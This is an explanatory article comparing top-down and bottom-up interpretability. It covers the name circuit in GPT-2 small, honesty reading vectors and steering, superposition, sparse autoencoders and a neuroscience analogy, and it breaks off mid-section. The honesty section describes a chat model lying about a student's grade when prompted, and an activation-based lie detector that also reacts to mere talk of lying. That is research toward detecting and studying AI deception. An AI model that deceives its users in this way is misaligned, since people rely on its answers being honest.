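# Top-down and bottom-up interpretability: reading whole concepts or reconstructing mechanisms from parts

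## Two studies that show the two approaches

Top-down and bottom-up interpretability are two approaches to explaining how an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, works internally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Interpretability researchers try to find out what it learned and why it behaves as it does. In the top-down approach, they start from a high-level concept or function, such as honesty, and study how the network's internal activity represents it. In the bottom-up approach, they start from the network's components and connections and build up an explanation of its behaviour. The main example of bottom-up work is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people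 can understand.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, picks the right name to finish a sentence. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for honesty in the activity of much larger chat models, including LLaMA-2 chat models from 2023, and used what they found to change the models' answers. Both papers are old by the standards of this field, but their vocabulary is still current, and so are most of the doubts they raise.

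### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that turns each token into a list of numbers and updates those lists through a stack of layers.

A network's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text. "An activation" usually means the list of numbers computed at one layer for one input, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Much of what follows is about the directions of these arrows.

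Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns percentages to that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from them in those proportions. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with high percentages. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands that position's list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the network's neurons.

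Every head and every MLP adds its output to a running total at its position, which researchers call the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ stands for the total after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention heads}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The final total is therefore a sum of separate contributions, so a researcher can ask what one head added. The network uses the total at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

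### A circuit that finds the right name

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The team generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

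What they wanted was a circuit: a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. Their basic tool was activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves the activations, then runs it on another input and, partway through, overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the output changes, that component was carrying some information that differs between the two inputs and on which the output depends. With $M$ as the measure of success, the importance of a component $S$ on an input $x$ is

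$$M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ overwritten})$$

The choice of the other input determines what the experiment measures. Wang and colleagues took their replacement values from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. No name appears twice in these sentences, so nothing marks one name as the answer. If patching a head with these values greatly reduces the logit difference, the head was helping to tell Mary from John.

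Replacing a head's activation can affect the output directly or through later heads that use its output, and a plain patch mixes the two effects. The team therefore introduced path patching, which changes a head's activation only along its direct route to a chosen destination and holds the other heads at their ordinary values.

They then worked backwards from the output. When they tested each head's direct effect on the logits, only a few heads in the last layers mattered. Three raised Mary's lead over John and two lowered it. The three helpful heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average, and a separate test showed that they copy almost any name they attend to. That explains how "Mary" gets to the output, but not why these heads attend to Mary rather than John. The researchers used path patching into the part of these heads that determines where they attend, and found four more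 heads in the middle layers. Patching those four shifted the copying heads' attention back towards the first "John". The four attend mostly to the second "John", so the researchers next used patching to look for heads that write information at that position.

The full circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12), which Wang and colleagues sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
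|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
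| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are out of action |

The first five classes together carry out a simple procedure: list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The last two are unexpected. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. They found the backup heads when they disabled all three name movers to check for other heads with the same job. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying.

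They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads transmit the name "John" or the position where "John" first appeared in the sentence. They built sentences that reversed or scrambled one signal and left the other alone, then patched in the heads' activations from those sentences. The logit difference was close to $2.31P + 0.99T$, where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, scrambled or reversed name. Position has more than twice the effect of the name, so the heads mostly transmit where the name first appeared.

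To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for, Wang and colleagues switched off every attention head outside it by replacing the head's activation with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the original difference. This figure covers only the attention heads, because all the MLPs kept running. Disabling every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, and the team did not study what the MLPs contribute.

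The 87% is also a weaker result than it looks. A cut-down version of the circuit with 13 heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the full circuit did, although it leaves out heads that the model can fall back on. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, which they call completeness. If the same heads are removed from the circuit and from the whole model, the two should still behave alike. They did when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. When a search algorithm picked heads to make the gap as wide as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original effect. The account therefore failed almost entirely for some combinations of heads, as Wang and colleagues themselves reported.

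The explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When the researchers inserted a short sentence about Mary between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. With a control sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, but the prediction is still a fair test of the explanation.

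Researchers have since automated much of the search. Barez and colleagues describe methods that test and prune connections one by one, and faster ones that estimate the importance of every connection from two runs of the network and one backward pass (which calculates how sensitive the output is to each internal value). Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits the cases that GPT-2 small gets wrong and reports that the model is about 80% accurate. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names, which may explain the difference. The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 describes its main parts in an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), though it credits the discovery to the wrong laboratory.

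### Reading honesty from a chat model

Zou and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, took the top-down approach. They chose a trait that people care about and looked for a pattern that goes with it in a chat model's activations. In *Representation Engineering*, the center's plain-language summary of the paper, the researchers compare this to watching a brain in an MRI scanner. The paper takes its basic outlook from cognitive neuroscience.

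In their usage, a truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model asserts what it holds to be true, even when it is mistaken. Studying honesty therefore requires some access to what the model "holds" to be true, which they hoped to get from its activations. The procedure has three steps.

The first step is to design the stimuli. The team gave a chat model a set of true statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, so the instruction is the main thing that varies. For concepts that vary by degree, such as happiness, they instead prompted the model to consider how much of the concept a given text contains.

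The second step is to collect activations. For honesty, the researchers recorded the activation at every token of the model's response, reasoning that the model has to exercise honesty throughout. For a concept, they usually recorded only the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

The third is to fit a linear model, which here means finding one direction in activation space. They subtracted the "dishonest" activation from the "honest" one in each pair, which cancels whatever the two have in common. They then flipped the sign of every second difference and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most. Principal component analysis measures variation around the average, so if all the differences pointed the same way, subtracting the average would remove most of their shared direction. With half of them flipped,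 that direction becomes the main axis of variation. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

The resulting direction is a concept vector, or "reading vector" in the paper's terms. To read a new activation $h$ with this vector $v$, a researcher multiplies them entry by entry and adds the products, $h^\top v$. A high total means the activation lies far along the honesty direction.

On held-out examples of the same kind, the vector distinguished the two instructions more than 90% of the time. This is a modest test, since the vector was derived from those instructions. Zou and colleagues also tried it where nobody had mentioned honesty and the model had a reason to deceive. They built a lie detector that sums the vector's scores over 20 middle layers, then gave the model a story about a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must now report a D-. When the prompt stressed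 that the student badly needed a good grade, the model claimed a B+, and the detector's score rose. But the score also rose at the words "say that I did better" in the honest version of the answer, where the model mentions lying only to reject it. The detector evidently responds to the topic of lying as well as to lies. These are worked examples with no measured error rate, and the researchers leave a fuller evaluation to later work.

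Reading only establishes a correlation. To show that a direction affects behaviour, Zou and colleagues used steering, which means adding a concept vector to the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. When a model had instructions to lie, adding the honesty vector made it name the world's highest mountain correctly. Subtracting the vector made an otherwise accurate model give a wrong answer. But in a parallel experiment on utility (how good or bad a situation is for the people in it), the direction that read the concept most accurately had almost no effect on the model's text when the researchers steered with it.

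The paper's best-known result is on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For the hardest multiple-choice version, the usual zero-shot score is how often the model gives the right option the highest probability, with no worked examples in the prompt. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 chat model scored 35.9% without steering and 54.0% with it, the best result on that test at the time.

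| Method | 7-billion-weight model | 13-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| One fixed honesty vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Fine-tuning towards honest activations | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The fixed vector that the three steps produce raised the larger model's score by only 6.5 points. The 18.1-point gain came from a contrast vector. The researchers run each question through the model two more times, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, then steer with the difference between the two runs. This creates a new vector for every question and takes more than three times the computation. The headline result is probably more fairly described as amplifying an instruction than as turning up a single honesty dial inside the network. The instruction alone does not explain the gain,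 since Zou and colleagues found that just telling the model to be truthful did not raise its score.

They also used concept vectors to pick answers on TruthfulQA without steering the models. Averaged over three model sizes, this raised accuracy from 32.3% to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which stimuli they started from. These results support the claim that the activations contain usable information about the right answer that the ordinary output does not reflect. They go further than the data support when they conclude that models often "knowingly" give answers that they represent as false. Some of the information was also available without looking at the activations. When asked to rate in words how truthful each answer was, the 13-billion-weight model scored 50.3%, about as well as the vectors did (49.6% to 54.2%). The vectors had a clearer advantage in the 70-billion-weight model,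 scoring 65.9% to 69.8% against 59.2% for the verbal ratings.

The paper includes a caveat about its experiments on ordinary question-answering benchmarks. An activation has far more dimensions than there are examples, and a small sample may share a superficial feature unrelated to correctness. The main direction of variation then captures that feature, and a small fraction of runs do much worse than the reported average. The researcher cannot tell from the procedure alone when this has happened.

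### Why neither study uses single neurons

The honesty vector runs across a whole activation and the name circuit consists of attention heads, so neither study explains anything in terms of individual neurons. Neurons are awkward units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction shared among many neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. If each feature is rare, two features seldom occur together, so the slight overlap between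 their directions does little harm. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The team said it was very unclear how far this applies to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to unrelated things even when the network has room to store each feature separately.

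If features do lie along shared directions, someone has to find those directions, and this is the job of a sparse autoencoder. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. One half, the encoder, turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry of $z$ has its own direction, and the other half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the non-zero entries, each in proportion to its entry, to produce an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the original. In the standard version, training minimises

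$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most strongly. The main difference from the procedure of Zou and colleagues is that nobody has to name a concept in advance. Many of the features respond to a single recognisable thing far more cleanly than neurons do. Later circuit studies have often traced connections between features rather than between whole heads, though researchers dispute how faithful the reconstructions are.

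### What each study leaves out

Wang and colleagues can say which parts of GPT-2 small perform the task, in what order, and what passes between them. They can also estimate roughly how much their account misses. But the circuit covers only one kind of sentence in one small model. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, the team found that some of the heads that most affected its output did not attend to the names at all. The circuit would be of very little use to a researcher who wanted to know whether a chatbot was deceiving its users.

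That researcher could use Zou and colleagues' method right away. It needs a few dozen examples, it ran on models of up to 70 billion weights, and much the same steps produced vectors for morality, power and emotion. The method does not show how the network arrives at its position along the honesty direction, or which later components use it. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about steering in general. Steering gives evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but a vector can work by disturbing several features at once, and the same concept may have other representations that nobody has found. The honesty experiments also have no counterpart to the completeness test, so they do not estimate how much of the model's honest or dishonest behaviour the vector fails to capture.

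The two teams studied different models and different behaviours. The part-by-part analysis that worked for names may be harder to apply to honesty, or perhaps nobody had yet put in the effort. The two papers don't provide enough evidence to tell which.

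## What "top-down" and "bottom-up" mean

The honesty study and the name circuit study differ in several ways. Zou and colleagues worked from a named concept and whole activations, while Wang and colleagues worked from individual attention heads. But Wang and colleagues also chose their task in advance, so they started from something high-level too. Which difference makes a study top-down or bottom-up depends on who is using the words. Researchers use them for at least five distinctions, which often go together but don't have to.

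### Five distinctions

The most familiar distinction is the unit of analysis, which is whatever an explanation treats as basic. Zou and colleagues use the representation, a pattern of activity across many neurons. Bottom-up researchers usually choose something smaller. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as taking features as the fundamental unit and assuming that weights connect them into circuits. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts microscopic circuits with the activity of whole populations of neurons.

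This line is blurry, because a feature, like a concept vector, is often spread across many neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) counts studies of the geometry of large populations as mechanistic interpretability, alongside work on neurons, circuits and sparse features. The size of a unit also has little to do with how abstract its content is. Zou and colleagues mention a network that learned to predict the next token in reviews and developed a single neuron that tracked sentiment, a fairly high-level concept.

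A second distinction is whether the researcher starts with a hypothesis or with data. One task in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) is to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, contains every number exactly once. A network could sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. It could also look for duplicates, since a list of ten without duplicates must contain all ten numbers. A researcher who starts with hypotheses writes down both procedures and checks which one matches the network's internal states. A researcher who starts with data finds the components that matter for the task and then tries to work out what they do.

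Anthropic defended the data-first order in a 2023 essay on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The essay describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of small pieces without a prior theory, and concedes that this is a strange choice when one could go straight to the questions people care about. Its reason is that, in Anthropic's experience, researchers easily draw wrong conclusions about neural networks. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, reply that bottom-up work has assumptions of its own. Researchers have to choose which components to examine, on which inputs and at what level of detail, and a human usually interprets the results. For example, some researchers assumed that individual neurons would carry interpretable concepts, but evidence for superposition then pointed towards directions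 instead. Nobody starts without assumptions, but the two orders differ because a researcher who has not yet committed to an algorithm can still be surprised by what the components do.

A separate question is where the concepts come from. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes finding the roles of given components from finding components for given roles. In the second case, the researcher starts with a list of human concepts and looks for where the network represents them. This requires no hypothesis about how the network computes, and the honesty study had none. Researchers can also name a concept without labelling examples of it. Zou and colleagues put the concept's name into their prompts but left most of the examples unlabelled, partly because human labels would introduce human biases. They thought this would matter for finding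 representations that go beyond human knowledge. An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, assumes even less. It looks for an axis along which a statement and its negation receive consistent probabilities, but Sharkey and colleagues note that it still needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

The terms can also describe whether researchers take a whole apart or put parts together. The forum dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* describes bottom-up work as matching low-level components to parts of an algorithm and working upward. For Sharkey and colleagues, however, reverse engineering begins with decomposition: researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. Zou and colleagues list decomposition as top-down. These accounts mostly don't conflict, because Zou and colleagues mean splitting a large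 problem into smaller ones, while Sharkey and colleagues mean splitting a network. Most projects do some of each.

The last distinction is between functional and mechanistic explanation. A functional explanation describes the role an internal state plays, such as making the model's answers more honest. A mechanistic explanation, in the classic sense that Vilas and colleagues adopt, identifies the parts, what each part does, and how their organisation in space and time produces the phenomenon. Much "mechanistic" research falls short of this standard because it locates a component that affects the output without specifying how the component works. Vilas and colleagues cite the name circuit as a good example of work that goes further. They also warn that the term "mechanistic interpretability" can mislead, since top-down researchers study mechanisms too.

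### The contrast in *Representation Engineering*

In an appendix, Zou and colleagues set out a two-column list of what they associate with each approach. Their list has seven rows. Paraphrased, with the distinction that each row seems to draw, it looks like this:

| Bottom-up | Top-down | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Put things together | Take things apart | Composing or decomposing |
| Work with small pieces | Work with large pieces | Unit of analysis |
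| Study neurons, circuits and mechanisms | Study representations | Unit of analysis |
| Resembles the biology of the brain | Resembles the psychology of the mind | Unit of analysis and kind of explanation |
| Explain by mechanism | Explain by function | Kind of explanation |
| Find small subsystems, join them to solve a larger problem, repeat | Split a large problem into smaller ones by finding subsystems, repeat | Composing or decomposing |
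| Microscopic | Macroscopic | Unit of analysis |

The seven rows cover only three of the five distinctions. They leave out whether the researcher starts with a hypothesis and whether the concepts come from the researcher or the network. This is surprising, because the most obvious feature of the honesty study is that the researchers named the concept first.

This list separates the two approaches mainly by their unit of analysis, as does the text around it. Zou and colleagues doubt that it is useful to derive a network's representations from the interactions of its neurons. They accept that this is possible in principle, just as one could understand a computer program from its assembly code, the low-level instructions that the processor runs. But they think representations deserve study at their own level, and that representation engineering is no more a branch of mechanistic interpretability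 than biology is a branch of chemistry. They also call for research of both kinds, with the aim of eventually connecting the two levels.

### How the same study gets different labels

The name circuit is a standard example of bottom-up work. It counts as bottom-up for Zou and colleagues because its units are components. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) would classify it the same way. This review calls mechanistic interpretability bottom-up because it studies features, neurons, layers and connections to find precise causes. It reserves "top-down" for concept-based methods, such as representation engineering and probing, which search a model's representations for high-level concepts.

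*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, November 2025), a survey, describes *all* mechanistic methods as top-down because they set out to uncover the mechanisms behind a model's input-output behaviour. On this usage, the name circuit is top-down. Its introduction also describes researchers mapping low-level components to parts of an algorithm and building upward, which nearly everyone else calls bottom-up. These descriptions don't really conflict, because "top-down" here refers to the starting point, and a researcher can start from a behaviour and still build the explanation out of components.

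Sun and Toneva apply both labels *within* mechanistic interpretability. They divide this research into two stages, isolating the relevant part of the network and attaching an algorithm to it. In bottom-up methods, researchers isolate the part first, whereas in top-down methods they first propose candidate algorithms and then try to align them with the network. Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind such tests. The name circuit is still bottom-up by this definition, but the honesty vector is hard to place because Zou and colleagues proposed no algorithm.

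Sun and Toneva point out that software can automate the alignment, but people have to invent the candidate algorithms, and for a complex task it may be unclear where to begin. In circuit discovery, researchers can state the search as a precise optimisation problem, but working out what the circuit means takes a lot of manual effort. Both approaches struggle with general next-token prediction, because nobody can easily write down an algorithm for it and a circuit search might return the whole network. Sun and Toneva also cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that neither approach singles out one correct explanation, since several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm.

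*UniCog* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses "top-down" most broadly, for any method that begins with observable behaviour and explains it through representations. It includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to the output, although it says it follows Zou and colleagues, who treat saliency maps as a separate approach that gives little insight into internal representations.

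### Four hard cases

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from an activation. For a yes-or-no property it computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ matches the labels people gave the examples. Since $w$ is a direction in activation space, it is very similar to a concept vector. Barez and colleagues describe studies from the 2010s that used probes to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as grammatical categories or sentence length.

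Probing looks top-down in nearly every respect, because the researcher names a property and reads it from the whole activation. But Barez and colleagues describe 2019 work in which Dalvi and colleagues used a probe's weights to find the individual neurons most associated with a concept. That work still started from a concept, but it examined single neurons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although it is older than the field of mechanistic interpretability. The label seems a poor fit if "mechanistic" implies a causal explanation. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, so its results are hypotheses that need a causal test.

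Sparse autoencoders are considered bottom-up because nobody names the features in advance, but like the honesty study, they look for directions in a whole activation. Sharkey and colleagues point out a more serious complication, which is that a sparse autoencoder decomposes the activations that a network's mechanisms take in and put out, not the mechanisms themselves. Researchers need to do further work to learn what produces a feature or what uses it. A list of features therefore gives them new units and a vocabulary, but not yet a mechanistic explanation.

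"Discovered" also needs some qualification. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment by Kissane and others on the concept of refusing a harmful request. Autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusal, while those trained on text in a chat format did. The researchers hadn't specified refusal as a concept to find, but their choice of data determined whether the autoencoders found it.

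Liu and colleagues combine the two styles. They used a transformer with a sparse layer modelled on these autoencoders to turn written solutions to maths problems into a short list of active dimensions. They then compared solutions to problems that earlier researchers had rewritten in set ways, for example by paraphrasing them, removing a necessary condition or requiring backward reasoning. Each kind of rewriting stood for one cognitive ability. Any two kinds shared between 82% and 97% of their active dimensions, and the dimensions they did not share identified the ability with a precision of 0.72. Liu and colleagues started with named abilities but had to discover the dimensions, so their label for the method, "top-down", is reasonable for the abilities but would be misleading for the dimensions.

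Circuit discovery is hard to classify because it begins with a chosen behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues break it into steps: define a task, divide the network into parts, find the parts and connections that matter, propose and test roles for them, and validate the result. They classify the first step as concept-based, since people decide what counts as an instance of the task. That decision can distort the later steps. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller and others, which found that performance varies a lot between examples of a single task, so a circuit can match the network well on average and badly on a particular example. They therefore suggest learning the division into tasks from the network instead of choosing it. That would bring circuit discovery closer to being data-first, as its defenders already claim it is.

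A researcher can also steer a model with a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The arithmetic is the same as for the honesty vector, and only the origin of the direction differs. Sharkey and colleagues treat this kind of edit as a way to validate a bottom-up interpretation. They cite a 2024 study by Templeton and others in which editing a large language model on the basis of an interpretation changed its behaviour in predictable ways. So steering can be part of either approach. A successful edit is evidence about what the feature does, but not about how the network computes it. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Farrell and others, which used learned features to remove knowledge from a model and found that the features did not quite match human concepts. Concepts that come from the network may therefore be less convenient for a researcher with a specific concept in mind.

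The table below places these methods, the honesty vector and the testing of a proposed algorithm against the five distinctions.

| Method | Unit of analysis | What comes first | Source of concepts | Composing or decomposing | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty vector | Whole activation | A concept | Named, examples mostly unlabelled | Neither | Functional |
| Linear probe | Whole activation, sometimes then neurons | A concept | Named, examples labelled | Neither | Functional at most, since it shows only a correlation |
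| Sparse autoencoder | Features within an activation | Data | Discovered, named afterwards | Decomposes activations | Neither without further work |
| Circuit discovery | Components or features, and their connections | A task, then data | Task named, roles discovered | Decomposes the network, then composes an account | Mechanistic |
| Steering with a discovered feature | One feature | Data, then a guess about the feature | Discovered | Neither | Functional |
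| Testing a proposed algorithm | Steps of the algorithm, matched to parts of the network | A hypothesis | Named | Decomposes the task | Mechanistic, if the match is correct |

Circuit discovery, the most prominent bottom-up method, has both top-down and bottom-up features in three of the table's five columns. Someone who knows only that a method is "bottom-up" could make a decent guess about its unit of analysis, but not much else.

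### Which disagreements are about more than words

A disagreement about labels is merely verbal if both sides describe the method in the same way and expect the same results from it. By that test, the question of whether circuit discovery is top-down is verbal. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka know that it ends in components, and Bereska and Gavves know that it often starts from a behaviour. Most arguments about what counts as mechanistic are verbal too. Sharkey and colleagues include Zou and colleagues' work on representational spaces in mechanistic interpretability, although Zou and colleagues had contrasted their own approach with it. Each side could accept the other's usage without changing its mind about any network.

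The source of the concepts matters because a network may not use the ones people expect. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. People would probably add the numbers by carrying digits. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A researcher who had looked only for carrying would have missed it. How often this happens with concepts such as honesty has to be tested, and may well differ from one concept to the next. This issue doesn't cleanly separate top-down from bottom-up work, since circuit researchers also name their tasks.

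The main dispute is whether an explanation can stop at representations or must also cover the components that produce and use them. A mechanistic researcher can accept that the honesty direction exists and that adding it makes a model more truthful, but still hold that nobody understands the model's honesty until they know which components write to that direction and which read it. Zou and colleagues can accept that these components exist but still think tracing them is the wrong way to study honesty. If representations are enough, studying them carefully should let a researcher predict how the model will behave in new situations. If they aren't, those predictions should fail in ways that only the components can explain. The lie detector reacted when a model mentioned lying only to reject it, which might be a failure of this kind, or the detector might just need better examples.

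## Two neuroscientific views of cognition used as models

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the brain, and Zou and colleagues modelled their approach on one side of it. They drew on *Two views on the cognitive brain*, a 2021 article in which the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer ask what should come first in an explanation of cognition. On the Sherringtonian view, explanation starts with particular neurons and their connections, as in Charles Sherrington's account of reflexes from the early 1900s. On the Hopfieldian view, it starts with patterns of activity across many neurons, following John Hopfield's work from the 1980s, which showed how a network can compute through the joint activity of all its units.

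Barack and Krakauer define cognition as computation over representations that results in behaviour, and they set strict criteria for a representation. It has to be about something, it can be right or wrong, it can combine with others in systematic ways, and it can occur without its usual cause. The brain also has to use it as well as produce it. Finding that part of the visual system responds whenever someone sees a picture of an aeroplane would not be enough. Researchers would also need to find the same activity when the person is planning a trip or talking about last summer's flight.

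### First-level and second-level explainers

Suppose a ball breaks a window because the ball is fast and hard and the glass is brittle. Barack and Krakauer call these properties first-level explainers because they directly answer why the window broke. The way someone threw the ball explains its speed, and the molecular structure of the glass explains its brittleness. These are second-level explainers because they explain the first-level ones. The explanation can continue further, for example to the physiology of throwing.

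Their main point is that something does not become a first-level explainer just by explaining another explainer. The molecules explain why the glass is brittle, but the answer to "why did the window break?" is still that a fast ball hit brittle glass. On the Sherringtonian view, the first-level explainers of cognition are individual neurons and their detailed connections. On the Hopfieldian view, they are properties of a neural space, which has one dimension for each neuron, with the neuron's firing rate as the position along it. This is the brain's version of activation space. Hopfieldians treat neurons and connections as second-level explainers, while accepting that they produce the activity in that space.

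In AI, the question is whether the first answer to why a chat model lied should include the components that produce its honesty direction, or whether they belong only in the answer to a follow-up question.

Barack and Krakauer compare two positions on what explains cognition. The "neuron+" doctrine is that cells *and their interconnections* explain it, and its supporters can still talk about groups of cells. The "population+" doctrine is that populations explain it, although single neurons make up those populations and a few may dominate them. Evidence that a group of neurons is involved in some ability therefore doesn't decide between the two. Barack and Krakauer consider these positions stronger than the ones in the usual description of the dispute, where the neuron doctrine makes the single neuron the basic unit of explanation and the population doctrine gives that role to groups of neurons.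 They reject that description because nobody ever thought that one cell in the retina could capture a whole scene.

### Each view at two levels

Barack and Krakauer describe each view at two of the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry it out.

| | Sherringtonian view | Hopfieldian view |
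|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic level | Nodes transform signals and pass them along specific weighted connections. Individual nodes carry the representations. | Representational spaces, with computation as movement within a space or transformation from one space to another |
| Implementational level | Particular neurons, circuits and chemical pathways | The combined activity of many neurons |
| Example | A reflex circuit in which the neurons for one muscle inhibit those for the opposing muscle | A network that settles into one of several stable patterns, each standing for a memory or a decision |

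A Sherringtonian can describe an algorithm without mentioning any biology, since different physical circuits can implement the same pattern of connections. Barack and Krakauer allow the nodes in this pattern to be whole brain areas instead of neurons, which matters for the comparison with AI.

### How monkeys judge moving dots

Their example of a Sherringtonian explanation is a long line of research on a simple decision. A monkey watches a field of dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in an area of the visual system called MT respond to motion in a preferred direction, and they fire faster when more of the dots move that way. They send signals to the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP. A LIP neuron that favours "right" adds up the difference between the two kinds of MT signal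 over time. Leaving out noise and a constant offset, its activity is proportional to

$$\int_0^t \big(r_{\text{right}}(s) - r_{\text{left}}(s)\big)\,ds$$

where $r_{\text{right}}$ and $r_{\text{left}}$ are the firing rates of the MT neurons that prefer each direction, $s$ runs over the time since the motion began, and $t$ is the present moment. A LIP neuron that favours "left" adds up the opposite difference. Whichever reaches a threshold first determines where the monkey looks.

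The explanation gives every step to a type of neuron with known inputs and outputs. But Barack and Krakauer note that other researchers have since challenged these findings, and many LIP neurons don't add up evidence individually. The pattern becomes clear only in their combined activity. A Hopfieldian would therefore explain the same decision by the path the whole population takes through a representational space. On that account, a single MT neuron matters only because it helps shape the space.

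### How monkeys forget pictures

The Hopfieldian example is a memory task. A monkey sees two pictures, one after the other. Each appears for half a second and is followed by a one-second delay. In the recognition version, the monkey then sees a second pair and indicates whether it matches the first. In the recall version, it picks out the two original pictures, in order, from a set of three. Researchers recorded neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during the task.

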